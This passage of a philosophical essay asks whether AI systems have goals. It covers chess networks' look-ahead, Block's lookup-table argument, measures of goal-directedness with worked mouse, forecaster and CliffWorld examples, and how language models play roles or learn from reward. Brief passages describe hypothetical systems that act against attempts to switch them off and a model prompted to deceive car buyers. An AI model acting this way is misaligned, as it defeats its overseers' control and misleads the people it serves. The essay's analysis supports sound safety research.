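They also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, was enough to turn a 50% probability into 18% or less. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the later move from the network's internal activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% using a network with random weights.

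These were hard puzzles that the network solved, so the results don't show that it looks ahead in every position. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the traces of the seventh were faint. In puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the squares involved in one often made the network choose the other. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* is more sceptical. It examines whether networks do what chess players call calculation, which is playing out moves in one's head and evaluating the resulting position. The square of a future move can influence the network's choice even if the network doesn't calculate in this sense.

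### Whether looking ahead amounts to a goal

The chess network gives a move a higher probability because the move leads to checkmate. That is close to what we mean when we say that somebody moved a knight in order to give checkmate. Looking ahead alone is not enough for a goal, since weather forecasting also involves looking ahead.

However, a network could need the same ability just to predict what somebody else will do. Ruoss and colleagues mention Maia, a project that trained networks on 12 million human games to predict the moves of players at different levels. A network can better predict a strong player if it finds the checkmates that the player will see. If the player were trying to lose, a good predictor would look for ways to lose. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied learned by supervised training to match the results of an earlier Leela's searches, so its look-ahead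 could also be a way of predicting what a search would choose.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a further reason for caution. They worked out which move the same Leela network would choose if its calculation stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, the network ranked the right move first at a middle layer but chose a different move in its final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", and in 45.6% of them the right line ended in checkmate.

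The network was looking ahead in these positions much as it did in the puzzles it solved. A second output, which estimates each side's chances, rated the position after the right move higher than the one after the move the network chose in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. The network seems to have missed the right moves because most of them began a line that sacrificed material, and its later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers adjusted its internal activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

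The training objective didn't cause the mistakes. Leela's policy network learns to match the share of a search spent on each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of it went to the right move. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar mistake in a newer Leela network. It gave a checkmate in one move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%, apparently because it gave too much weight to defence.

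These mistakes don't prove that the network has no goal, since human players who want to win also sometimes see a sacrifice, lose their nerve and play something safe. But finding look-ahead inside a network isn't enough to show that the goal of winning governs its choices. In Leela, look-ahead competes with a tendency toward safe moves, and which one prevails depends on the position.

### A table that gives the same moves

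Suppose someone made a table of the DeepMind network's ratings for every possible move in every chess position. Nobody could build this table, because there are more than 10⁴⁰ positions, but a program that used it would play the same games as one that used the network.

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses a similar machine to argue that behaviour can't settle whether a system thinks. He was arguing against the view that a system is intelligent if it would respond sensibly to anything anyone might say to it. He imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation of a certain length. The machine finds a conversation on the list that starts with what the two sides have typed so far, and types the next line. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, but Block thinks it has no intelligence, because it only retrieves lines its programmers thought of.

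Block claims only that some ways of producing intelligent behaviour, such as looking it up, don't involve intelligence. He doesn't limit intelligence to human ways of thinking. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, he says, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their minds worked differently. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's use of language, not the nature of its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

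Block's point may seem easier to make about goals. He thought that older arguments had already refuted the idea that a desire is just a tendency to behave in a certain way. Someone who wants an ice cream won't take one if he thinks it is a tube of axle grease, so what he does also depends on what he believes. An actor can also behave as if he wants something when he doesn't.

But an actor who pretends to want to win at chess still has a goal, such as being paid. The example shows that we can't be sure which goal someone has from their behaviour alone. We need an example like the table to show that a system could behave as if it had a goal without having one.

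Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One works out each move from the rules, and the other looks it up in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, while the second loses to any competent opponent. Shah suggests that we say a system has a goal in order to predict what it will do in new circumstances, and saying that the table program has the goal of winning would not predict its moves under the new rules.

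The comparison is slightly unfair, because only the first program receives the new rules. A person who hadn't heard about the change would also keep trying to get three in a row, and she has a goal. If someone added a second table for the new rules, the two programs would again make the same moves, and Shah's test would no longer distinguish them. Block's reason for doubting the table would still apply.

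A reader of Shah's post suggested that a goal may be involved in creating the table, or even in specifying it. Shah agreed and added that this goal doesn't have to be inside the AI system. This seems right for the chess table. Its entries come from the network, whose ratings come from Stockfish, and Stockfish had to calculate which moves help win the game.

The Leela experiments suggest a difference between a network and a table of its moves that doesn't depend on intuitions about thinking. Sandmann and colleagues made Leela play more boldly in thousands of positions with a single kind of adjustment, because one tendency inside the network affected its choices in all of them. A table would record the same cautious choices as separate entries, and someone who wanted bolder play would have to change them one at a time. So Block's point seems to carry over in part, since two systems can make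 the same moves although only one contains anything that makes it favour safety. It is harder to say whether the network also contains a goal of winning.

### Whether the outputs depend on their effects

Matt MacDermott, a co-author of Bengio's paper, replied to the objection about labels in the same online discussion. He said that the paper's arguments represented Bengio's views more than his own. He argued that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when it rewards a system for the outcomes it causes, when those outcomes take longer to arrive, and when more of the world lies between the system and its reward.

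At one extreme, he puts systems that take many actions a second for years and learn from something like a company's stock price. He thinks a competent system trained this way is almost certain to be a powerful agent. He puts current language models trained with rewards many steps lower, because their tasks are shorter and less connected to the outside world. Systems are at the bottom if their training rates only their outputs, not the effects of those outputs. He considers these much less likely to become agents but doesn't rule it out.

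Another participant in the discussion argued that a predictor becomes an agent if people carry out the experiments it suggests. MacDermott replied that a powerful agent is worrying because it produces whatever outputs will bring about a certain result, even when people try to stop it, so its outputs must depend on how people will react. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, chooses its answers by some standard such as truth. Its answer stays the same however people respond to it, even if their responses lead to different results. He excluded predictions that affect whether they come true.

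The chess network passes this test. If an engineer changed the rule for choosing moves from "highest" rating to "lowest", a system that wanted White to win would have to reverse its ratings, giving the best move 8% and the worst 71%. The DeepMind network would keep giving the same ratings, and White would lose. Stockfish is also an oracle in this sense when people use it only to rate moves.

If Black has an extra piece defending the king, the rating of White's attack falls and the program plays a different move. The program's moves therefore depend on what Black could do to prevent a win, which is close to MacDermott's description of an agent. The program is like an agent to its opponent but like an oracle to its engineer, because its ratings depend on how Black could resist but not on anything the engineer might do. The kind of chess program that MacDermott warns about would also choose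 its moves according to whether someone was about to switch it off.

A critic who accepted that training is a matter of degree suggested that, because agency is useful, a system trained only on its outputs may need more computing power to become as capable, and that the extra power might bring agency with it. The chess evidence doesn't settle this. Leela's networks, which learn from the engine's games against itself, need less computation than DeepMind's, but Ruoss and colleagues attribute this to design features that suit chess, not to the kind of training.

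### Ratings copied from an engine that plays to win

MacDermott allowed that supervised training on the outputs of a strongly outcome-trained system could produce an agent, though he thought such cases unrepresentative. The DeepMind network is a mild version of this exception. Its training scored only how well it matched Stockfish's ratings, which puts it at the bottom of MacDermott's scale. But Stockfish searches for ways to win, so its ratings already record which moves help bring about that outcome. Butlin would say the network is not an agent, as he said about the copy of DQN.

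The way the researchers record Stockfish's ratings affects how much of Stockfish's pursuit of winning the network copies. Because they recorded every forced mate as 100%, the network learned how to reach winning positions but not how to finish the game. If they had also recorded every rating above 59% as 59%, the same training method would probably have produced a player that tried to get about one pawn ahead and then played aimlessly. Neither version of the training would have rewarded the network for an outcome.

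The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied was also trained only to match earlier results, yet it learned to look ahead. A system that ranks low on MacDermott's scale may therefore still have the abilities an agent needs. The scale works better if it also covers how people produced the training data. The chess network would then rank higher than a classifier that labels pandas, because the moves in its training data were chosen for what they would lead to, unlike the label "panda".

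Copying still differs from training on outcomes in a way that matters for safety, because a copy is unlikely to become much better than its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues point out that their method has this limit and needs a strong engine to begin with. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it had no teacher to limit it.

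## A simulated mouse whose goal-directedness is measured

MacDermott's scale sorts systems by how engineers trained them, but we can also measure how goal-directed a particular system looks from its behaviour. He had worked on this before that online discussion, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which builds on Dennett's intentional stance. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict what a system does by assuming it has a certain goal.

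### Scoring the mouse

The running example is a simulated mouse in the middle of a short corridor. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and moves left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

To measure how strongly this behaviour is directed at getting the cheese, we choose a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Here, getting the cheese scores +1 and missing it scores −1.

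We then work out how a mouse with this utility function would behave. A perfect one would always reach the cheese, but a clumsy mouse can want cheese too, so MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of success. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. For example, a mouse could succeed 80% of the time overall by always finding cheese on the right and finding it only 60% of the time on the left. The most random way to do equally well is to succeed 80% of the time on both sides. This gives a family of behaviours in which the probability of moving towards the cheese is

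e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

β measures how closely the mouse's choices follow the utility function. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random. At β = 0.69 it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and as β grows further, that share approaches 100%.

Finally, we find the member of the family that best predicts the real mouse, and compare it with random guessing. If a member predicts that the mouse will move towards the cheese with probability p, its average advantage in bits is

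0.8 log₂ p + 0.2 log₂(1 − p) + 1

| Predicted chance of moving towards the cheese | Bits gained over random guessing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.21 |
| 99% | −0.34 |

The best prediction is 80%, so this mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, the most possible for a choice between two options. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which turn these scores into 0.19 and 0.69.) In general, for a system that makes several decisions with n options each, the score is

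max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(action | observation) − log(1/n) ) ]

where π′ ranges over the family, the sum runs over the decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

The score measures evidence. Each bit doubles the odds that the mouse is following the cheese rather than moving at random, so ten perfect moves would multiply the odds by 1,024. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 1 bit, since it is just as unlikely to be doing so by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such a mouse could be given a negative score instead.

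### A goal beside a cliff

The measure was tested on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The program starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without going over a cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes pushes it one square closer to the cliff. It gets a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

In one experiment, they made the goal easier by extending it from one square to four, and each time scored a program that played perfectly. They also used a small neural network to search for whichever utility function best predicted the program's moves. The scores are in natural-logarithm units:

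| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual goal | Best score found for any goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual goal mostly falls as the goal gets easier, because more ways of moving would reach it, so success is weaker evidence that the program is pursuing it. The best score for any goal stays high because the program always heads for the nearest goal squares, and so behaves as if only those were its goal. With one goal square, the search found a lower score than the actual goal has, so the search can miss the best candidate.

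In the other experiment, the program moved at random some of the time. It scored 2.4 for the actual goal with 10% random moves and 0.20 with 50%. The fall from 37.8 to 2.4 is surprisingly steep, probably because the family in the definition makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas a program that picks random moves is as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. The search for any goal, which could fit its utilities to these mistakes, still found a score of 26.1 with 10% random moves.

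### Scoring a forecaster

Now replace the mouse with a forecaster that answers yes-or-no questions, and let the utility be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If it is right 90% of the time, the same calculation gives

0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 1 ≈ 0.53 bits

This assumes that the forecaster has access to the right answer and makes mistakes at random, like the mouse that can tell where the cheese is. Most forecasters make mistakes because their evidence misleads them. Suppose the evidence favours the right answer 90% of the time and the forecaster always gives the answer it favours. Nobody could do better with the same evidence, so the hypothesis that the forecaster is maximising its accuracy predicts every answer, and the score is a full bit. A plain classifier can therefore score as high for pursuing accuracy as a perfect mouse does for pursuing cheese.

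But a rubber stamp can score as high as a network on this measure. In the hospital with the small Bayesian network, a patient who tests positive has only a 15.4% chance of having the disease, so the most accurate yes-or-no answer is "healthy" for everyone. A network that gave the more likely answer would score 1 bit. So would a stamp that printed "healthy" on every file, as long as we counted "sick" as something it could have printed. The measure depends only on what a system does, so the stamp gets the same score even though it is right by luck.

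The score also grows with the number of possible outputs. A calculator that can display a million different numbers scores about 20 bits for each correct sum. MacDermott and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on the choice of variables, and that any system without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs. They conclude that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not reveal much. Accuracy is a slightly better target because it also depends on what is true, but the forecaster affects it only through its answers.

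The 0.53 bits show that we can predict the forecaster's answers well by assuming they are accurate. We would expect this of anything whose function is to answer accurately, whether or not it pursues anything, so the result doesn't refute the claim that the forecaster has no goal.

The result changes if the utility concerns something beyond the answer, such as whether the patient recovers. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect, so the network scores zero for recovery if nobody reads its answers. Suppose now that the doctors treat only the patients whom the network calls sick. Treatment after a positive test raises the chance of recovery from 87.7% to 92.7%, so a network that pursued recovery would answer "sick" after every positive test. An accurate network would still answer "healthy", because most patients who test positive are healthy.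 But it would score about two thirds of a bit for recovery anyway, because about 94% of patients test negative, and for them "healthy" is both the accurate answer and the one that leads to the better treatment. To find out whether a network pursues recovery, we need cases where the accurate answer is not the one that gives the patient the best chance of recovery.

### Other ways of measuring behaviour

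Random choice is a weak rival for any hypothesis to beat. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, instead compare the hypothesis that a system is an agent, which they describe by what it optimises, with the hypothesis that it is a device, which they describe by a rule for turning inputs into outputs. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

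In the paper's experiments, an object moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. It counts as an agent if it heads for one of the balloons, and as a device if it reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move, for instance by following the walls. The paper treats a thermostat as a borderline case, because the device description, "heat when the room is too cold", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the room near the set temperature". The descriptions differ much more in length for the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching ahead. Describing that network as a device takes a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. The same reasoning would favour calling the chess network's program an agent.

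"It gives the answer that its evidence favours" is as short a description of the forecaster as "it wants to be right", and makes the same predictions. An observer who knows what pandas look like can also predict an image classifier's labels by assuming that it labels pictures correctly, even though its list of weights is as long as AlphaGo's. The observer gains nothing by adding that it wants to label them correctly. A plain predictor therefore appears much less goal-directed in a comparison with devices than in a comparison with random choice.

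Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, have a different complaint about earlier measures, which is that they confuse pursuing a result with being able to achieve it. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

Researchers asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights the models could measure only roughly. Models often took too few measurements, although they could estimate heights better when that was their only task. Most therefore scored below 1. The forecaster that always follows its evidence scores (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 1, which would make it more goal-directed than most of these models. But it can't do less than its best, so the measure is better suited to systems that can.

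*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a newer protocol, by Chiappetta and Mahari, that tests whether a system persists in its goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to divert it. They took their idea of intention partly from American case law. The protocol's lowest level is for purely reactive systems, which would presumably include a plain forecaster.

### Changing what actions do

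None of these measures reliably excludes the rubber stamp, because each mainly looks at what a system does in its actual circumstances. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose changing the circumstances. They define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. They give the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

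Their own mouse stands on ice, with the cheese on the right 90% of the time. It goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If someone usually puts the cheese on the left instead, a mouse that learns of the change will start choosing left. It should also choose left if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way.

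The test can also separate ends from means. If we arrange for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up, it will no longer adapt to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting cheese. Maximum entropy goal-directedness can't make this distinction as easily. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system that affects an outcome only through an intermediate result scores at least as high for that result as for the outcome.

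A thermostat on its own fails the test because, as Levine points out, it would make a cold room colder if we wired it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change.

They treat trained networks similarly. If someone reversed the joystick, a DQN with frozen weights would keep steering the wrong way. Retraining it with the reversed joystick would produce a network that steered correctly. So the frozen network is generally not an agent, contrary to Butlin's view, though the network together with its training is. A network with frozen weights can sometimes pass the test, however. A language model might adapt if its instructions mentioned the reversed joystick, much as a person would.

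The frozen forecaster fails in the same way. But if engineers gave wrong answers the lower penalty, training would produce a network that answered wrongly, so the forecaster and its training together count as an agent whose goal is a low penalty. Now suppose that the penalty stays the same but doctors start treating only the patients whom the network calls healthy. Retraining on the same records would produce the same network, however many patients this harmed. This combined system adapts to how answers affect the penalty, but not to how they affect patients. Training that rewarded the network for each recovery would also adapt to how they affect patients.

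Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to a reinforcement learning system with two parts. A critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. Both count as agents. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's only goal is to follow the critic. Neither has reward as its goal, but together they steer towards it. Kenton and colleagues warn that someone who modelled the actor as a mere mechanism would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

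MacDermott, who also worked on this test, later criticised it with his colleagues. Whoever applies it has to label certain variables, such as how slippery the ice is, as mechanisms, but the paper doesn't define the term. The model of the mouse contains an agent when those variables are labelled, but essentially the same model contains none without the labels. They also prefer a score to a yes-or-no verdict and consider their own measure easier to use. They admit its main drawback is that the score may not hold in new circumstances, which Kenton and colleagues' test examines.

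### Whether goal-directedness can be objective

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to the idea of an objective measure concern odd cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, they say, wandering at random is indistinguishable from the best way of looking for it. They worry that any system would therefore count as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. They raise a similar worry about a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves.

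These objections fail against the definition as MacDermott and colleagues state it. When all behaviours lead to equally good results, the family contains only random behaviour, so the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the maximum, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. That is true, but a score of zero means the behaviour is no evidence of a goal.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is much stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or just a full stomach, and it might lose interest if it had to wait until tomorrow to eat. The cliff experiment supports this objection. When the goal had four squares, the goal the researchers had used to design the program scored 18.9, but a narrower one scored 35.4.

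Further experiments can rule out particular descriptions of a goal, though never every alternative. For example, if someone blocked the nearest goal squares, a program whose goal was to reach any of the four would head for the others. The objection therefore shows that behaviour in one setting can't identify a goal precisely, but not that there is no goal to identify.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that watch each other while looking for cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other is likely to do, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out. This is a serious obstacle to measuring AI systems that interact with people or each other. But being hard to calculate doesn't make goal-directedness subjective, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

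Looking inside a system may not avoid these problems. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose that a system is more goal-directed if it looks like the product of sparse rewards, which come in only a few situations and so require planning far ahead. To test a version of this idea, they trained some language models on only one randomly chosen token of each text and others on every token. A classifier could then tell the two groups apart by their internal activity, even when the models had learned from a different set of maths problems. Rajcic and Søgaard question whether sparse training corresponds to having goals. Their doubt seems justified, because predicting one token of an answer needn't take more planning than predicting all of them. The classifier may only have detected how the models were trained.

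Their more general objection is that different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so what a researcher learns from one may not apply to another. This makes a universal goal detector unlikely, but researchers can still study systems one at a time. Rajcic and Søgaard's failure to identify tasks from the raw weights of 1,000 small networks doesn't rule out this approach. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered the rough location of a goal from a language model's internal activity.

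Rajcic and Søgaard add that a goal may not be fully inside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. They also cite research on real mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain cells that track an animal's progress through a task. Mice may be able to reach a goal by following their progress, without explicitly representing the goal. If so, requiring a system to represent the outcome, as Minsky did for the tower-building program, would exclude some animals that seem to have goals.

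Every measure still depends on choices the observer makes. Kenton and colleagues accept this about their own test, noting that if a modeller leaves out what an agent really values, the test will wrongly identify the means as the goal. Abel and colleagues argue that the observer makes four such choices: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables could cause its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal, and what counts as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system.

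That doesn't follow. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the seats and another relative to the track, and both are facts about the passenger. Likewise, once we fix the utility function and the variables, the mouse scores 0.28 bits whoever does the calculation. The choice doesn't have to be arbitrary either, as Abel and colleagues suggest, because people usually have a reason to ask about one outcome and not another. A hospital that wants to know whether its network would skew its answers to get more patients treated should score it on how many patients get treated and test it on cases where an honest answer would leave the patient untreated.

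## A language model before and after training by reward

A hospital's network answers only one kind of question, so the hospital can decide which outcome to test it for. It is harder to say which outcome, if any, a language model might be pursuing, because the model can write about anything and play almost any role in a conversation. The answer may also change during training, because developers first train the model to predict text and later reward it for what it writes.

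### Predicting the next word

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Suppose a training text reads "After two days of antibiotics, the patient felt better." After "felt", the model might give "better" a probability of 40%. The penalty is −log p, as for a classifier, where p is the probability given to "better", and training makes "better" slightly more probable. The model then predicts what follows "better". Its next input would have been the same if it had given "better" only 1%, which is why Butlin groups next-word predictors with AlexNet and not with DQN.

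An online post about what its author calls goal agnosticism, *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, adds that training actively works against a desire to predict well. Suppose that half of the texts with a certain beginning turn out to be form letters, which are easy to predict to the end, and half turn out to be poems, which are hard. A model that wanted its later predictions to be right would prefer form letters, so it might give 90% to the word that starts one. Its average penalty for that word would then be

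0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 2.30 ≈ 1.20

instead of the 0.69 it would get for an accurate 50%. It would gain nothing in return, because half of the texts would still be poems. Training can teach the model to prepare for later words in its internal calculations, which it reuses as it moves through a text, but it can't teach the model to favour a word because of what that word leads to. The *FAQ* contrasts this with rewarding a model for the number of correct predictions over a whole episode, which would allow a desire to predict well to develop.

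Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero also deny that such a model is goal-directed relative to its corpus. But people write far more about wanting to recover than about wanting to stay ill, and the model reproduces that slant. A model can therefore be neutral relative to its corpus and still continue a text as someone with a goal would.

### Long texts and beam search

People mostly use language models to write. A program picks a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, so the model's outputs become part of its inputs. Butlin accepts that the abilities of an agent would be useful here. But the model learned its weights from texts written by people, and during that training no word became more probable because of what it led the model to write next. In this respect the model is like AlexNet on the website that shows more of whichever animal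 AlexNet has just named.

Some translation programs use a method called beam search, which compares whole sentences before choosing one. Suppose the model gives "It" a 60% chance of being the first word and "There" 40%. The best way to finish a sentence that starts with "It" has a probability of 30%, and the best way to finish one that starts with "There" has a probability of 90%. The two sentences then have probabilities of

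It …: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

There …: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

A program that always took the most likely next word would start with "It", while beam search starts with "There" because of the words that can follow it. This looks a lot like taking the key instead of the coin.

Butlin replies that the program's output is the whole sentence, and that the program doesn't choose the sentence for its effect on what it will have to translate next. A model might also learn to do something like beam search internally while choosing a single word, much as Leela's network seems to look ahead. Butlin says this wouldn't be agency either if it only helped the model predict the next word.

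Beam search is closer to R-Max than this reply suggests. Both combine a learned model of what follows what with a search that a programmer wrote. The remaining difference is that R-Max searches for actions that bring reward from its surroundings, while beam search looks only for a probable sentence. Butlin describes a hypothetical chatbot that would resemble R-Max in this respect. It would predict how the user would respond to each possible reply, evaluate the conversations that might result, and choose its reply on that basis. On this account, a plain predictor mainly lacks a way to rate where a conversation is going.

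### Playing someone who has a goal

Even if a next-word predictor has no goals, it has to model people who do. To plausibly continue an award speech by Taylor Swift, for example, a model needs some representation of what she believes and wants (Berger and Dung 2026, *Mask or Mind?*). People can use this ability by giving the model the right opening to continue. A predictor given a dialogue between a user and an assistant isn't tied to either role. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that it will write the assistant's answer and then the user's next question.

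Suppose someone prompts a model to sell used cars for more than they are worth. The model plays down the rust, flatters the customer and rejects a low offer. People disagree about whether anything here wants to sell a car.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who invented the car example, hold that only the character does. Berger and Dung illustrate this view with Hamlet. We can say that he killed Polonius because he mistook him for Claudius, without attributing that mistake to the actor. As in an improvised play, each new word narrows the range of characters the model could be playing. A human actor has goals of her own offstage, such as being paid, but Shanahan and colleagues think a language model has none and describe its behaviour as "role play all the way down". They still think a model playing someone with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a real person under threat.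 Berger and Dung note that Shanahan later suggested that some dialogue systems may be best understood as having beliefs and desires.

A role that never ends poses a difficulty for this view. The philosopher David Chalmers calls a state a "quasi-desire" if it is useful to attribute it to a system, whether or not it is a real desire. Berger and Dung report his view that if a model always behaves as a certain character would, it has that character's quasi-desires and isn't merely playing. A plain predictor, by contrast, drops its roles easily. If someone adds the line "The next day, the customer told her lawyer what had happened", it will continue as the lawyer and advise her to get her money back.

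The FAQ calls a system goal agnostic if it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, only a tendency to give certain outputs for certain inputs. Its crude example is a machine with a switch that makes it either do nothing or try to bring about the worst possible results. The machine as a whole has no preference until somebody sets the switch. A prompt works like a switch with an enormous number of positions, and the FAQ argues that very few of them produce anything dangerous.

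The FAQ expects this because training weakens preferences wherever they make predictions worse. Suppose a model learns from games of both ordinary chess and antichess, in which each player tries to lose. If a preference for losing carried over into ordinary chess, the model would predict moves badly there, and training would weaken the preference in that game. Preferences can therefore survive only when tied to the circumstances that call for them, and the more varied the data, the fewer can remain unconditional. The FAQ accepts that this argument needs varied data, and that a predictor trained to match one particular human perfectly would not be goal agnostic. Its judgment about that predictor is the reverse of Butlin's verdict on the copy of DQN, since he looks at how a system learned, while the FAQ looks at what it would do across all its inputs.

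A goal that depends on conditions is still a goal. A lawyer argues for whichever side hires her, but during the trial she wants to win. The FAQ is largely consistent with this, since it allows that a character who plays chess can have preferences about the board. Its main claim is that a system that has no goals by default gives people more chances to avoid producing a dangerous system.

On the third reading, interpretationism, we judge whether a system wants something by how useful it is to say so, as Dennett does. According to Berger and Dung, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman judge a theory of a model's beliefs and desires by how accurate and precise its predictions are and how easy it is to use. "It wants to sell the car for as much as it can" does well on all three. With that short description, we can predict how the model will answer a question about the rust, which nobody could work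 out by hand from the model's weights.

However, "it is playing a dishonest car seller" leads to the same predictions. Berger and Dung regard this as a general obstacle to testing theories of role play, because a good role player by definition behaves like its character. The two descriptions lead to different predictions when the story moves on to the lawyer. The supposed desire to sell cars then disappears, as "it plays whoever the text calls for" predicts. By the interpretationists' own standard, then, a plain predictor does not want to sell cars. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein ask a similar question: whether a model's outputs are stable enough that they are best explained as promoting goals.

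Interpretationism also requires little of a system for it to want something. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that some versions might attribute beliefs and desires even to thermometers, which is much the same problem as Dennett's lectern. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that the view doesn't require consciousness or any particular internal states. An interpretationist who says that a model has goals is therefore claiming much less than it may seem.

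### Reward for a correct answer

Developers also train language models to reason. The model writes out its working and then a final answer. A program checks only the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. One could still say the model is trained only to compute answers, but it computes each line of its working from text that includes the previous lines.

Take the problem "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5?" There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Suppose the model at first starts 80% of its attempts by adding 33 and 20. It usually answers 53, but in 10% of these attempts it corrects for the double counting before answering. In the other 20% it starts by writing "Some numbers are divisible by both", and it gets the right answer in 90% of those attempts.

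With a common type of reinforcement learning and a suitable step size, each round of training multiplies the odds of the second opening by e^(0.9 − 0.1), or about 2.2. Over three rounds, its probability rises from 20% to 36%, then to 55% and 73%, and the proportion of correct answers rises from 26% to 69%. The opening sentence isn't an answer, and the checking program ignores it. It becomes more common only because the model is more likely to arrive at 47 after writing it. If the model had instead learned to predict homework in which 80% of pupils began by adding, it would still begin that way 80% of the time, however many pupils got the problem wrong.

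Butlin (2022) says that a language model would need training in which its outputs affect its inputs, and a way to evaluate sequences of outputs, before it could produce a word for the sake of later words. Training by reward for correct answers provides both. Butlin doesn't discuss models trained this way, but the method resembles Monte Carlo control, which he counts as sufficient for agency. So on his account the model appears to acquire a goal.

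There is a way to resist this conclusion using Butlin's own treatment of beam search. He counted a translated sentence as a single output, and someone could count a whole solution as a single output too. The question comes in, the solution goes out, the reward arrives, and the next question has nothing to do with the last. This is a bandit problem, and Butlin says that systems for solving those are not generally agents. The training is the same on either description, because the logarithm of the probability of a solution is just a sum over its words:

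log P(solution) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + …

Treating each word as a separate output seems better, since it explains why the model mentions numbers divisible by both. Still, Butlin's verdict then depends on where one output stops and the next begins, which is awkward for him. The difficulty mostly disappears once a model can run code or search the web partway through a solution, because something other than the model then supplies part of its next input.

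### Right answers, reward or habit

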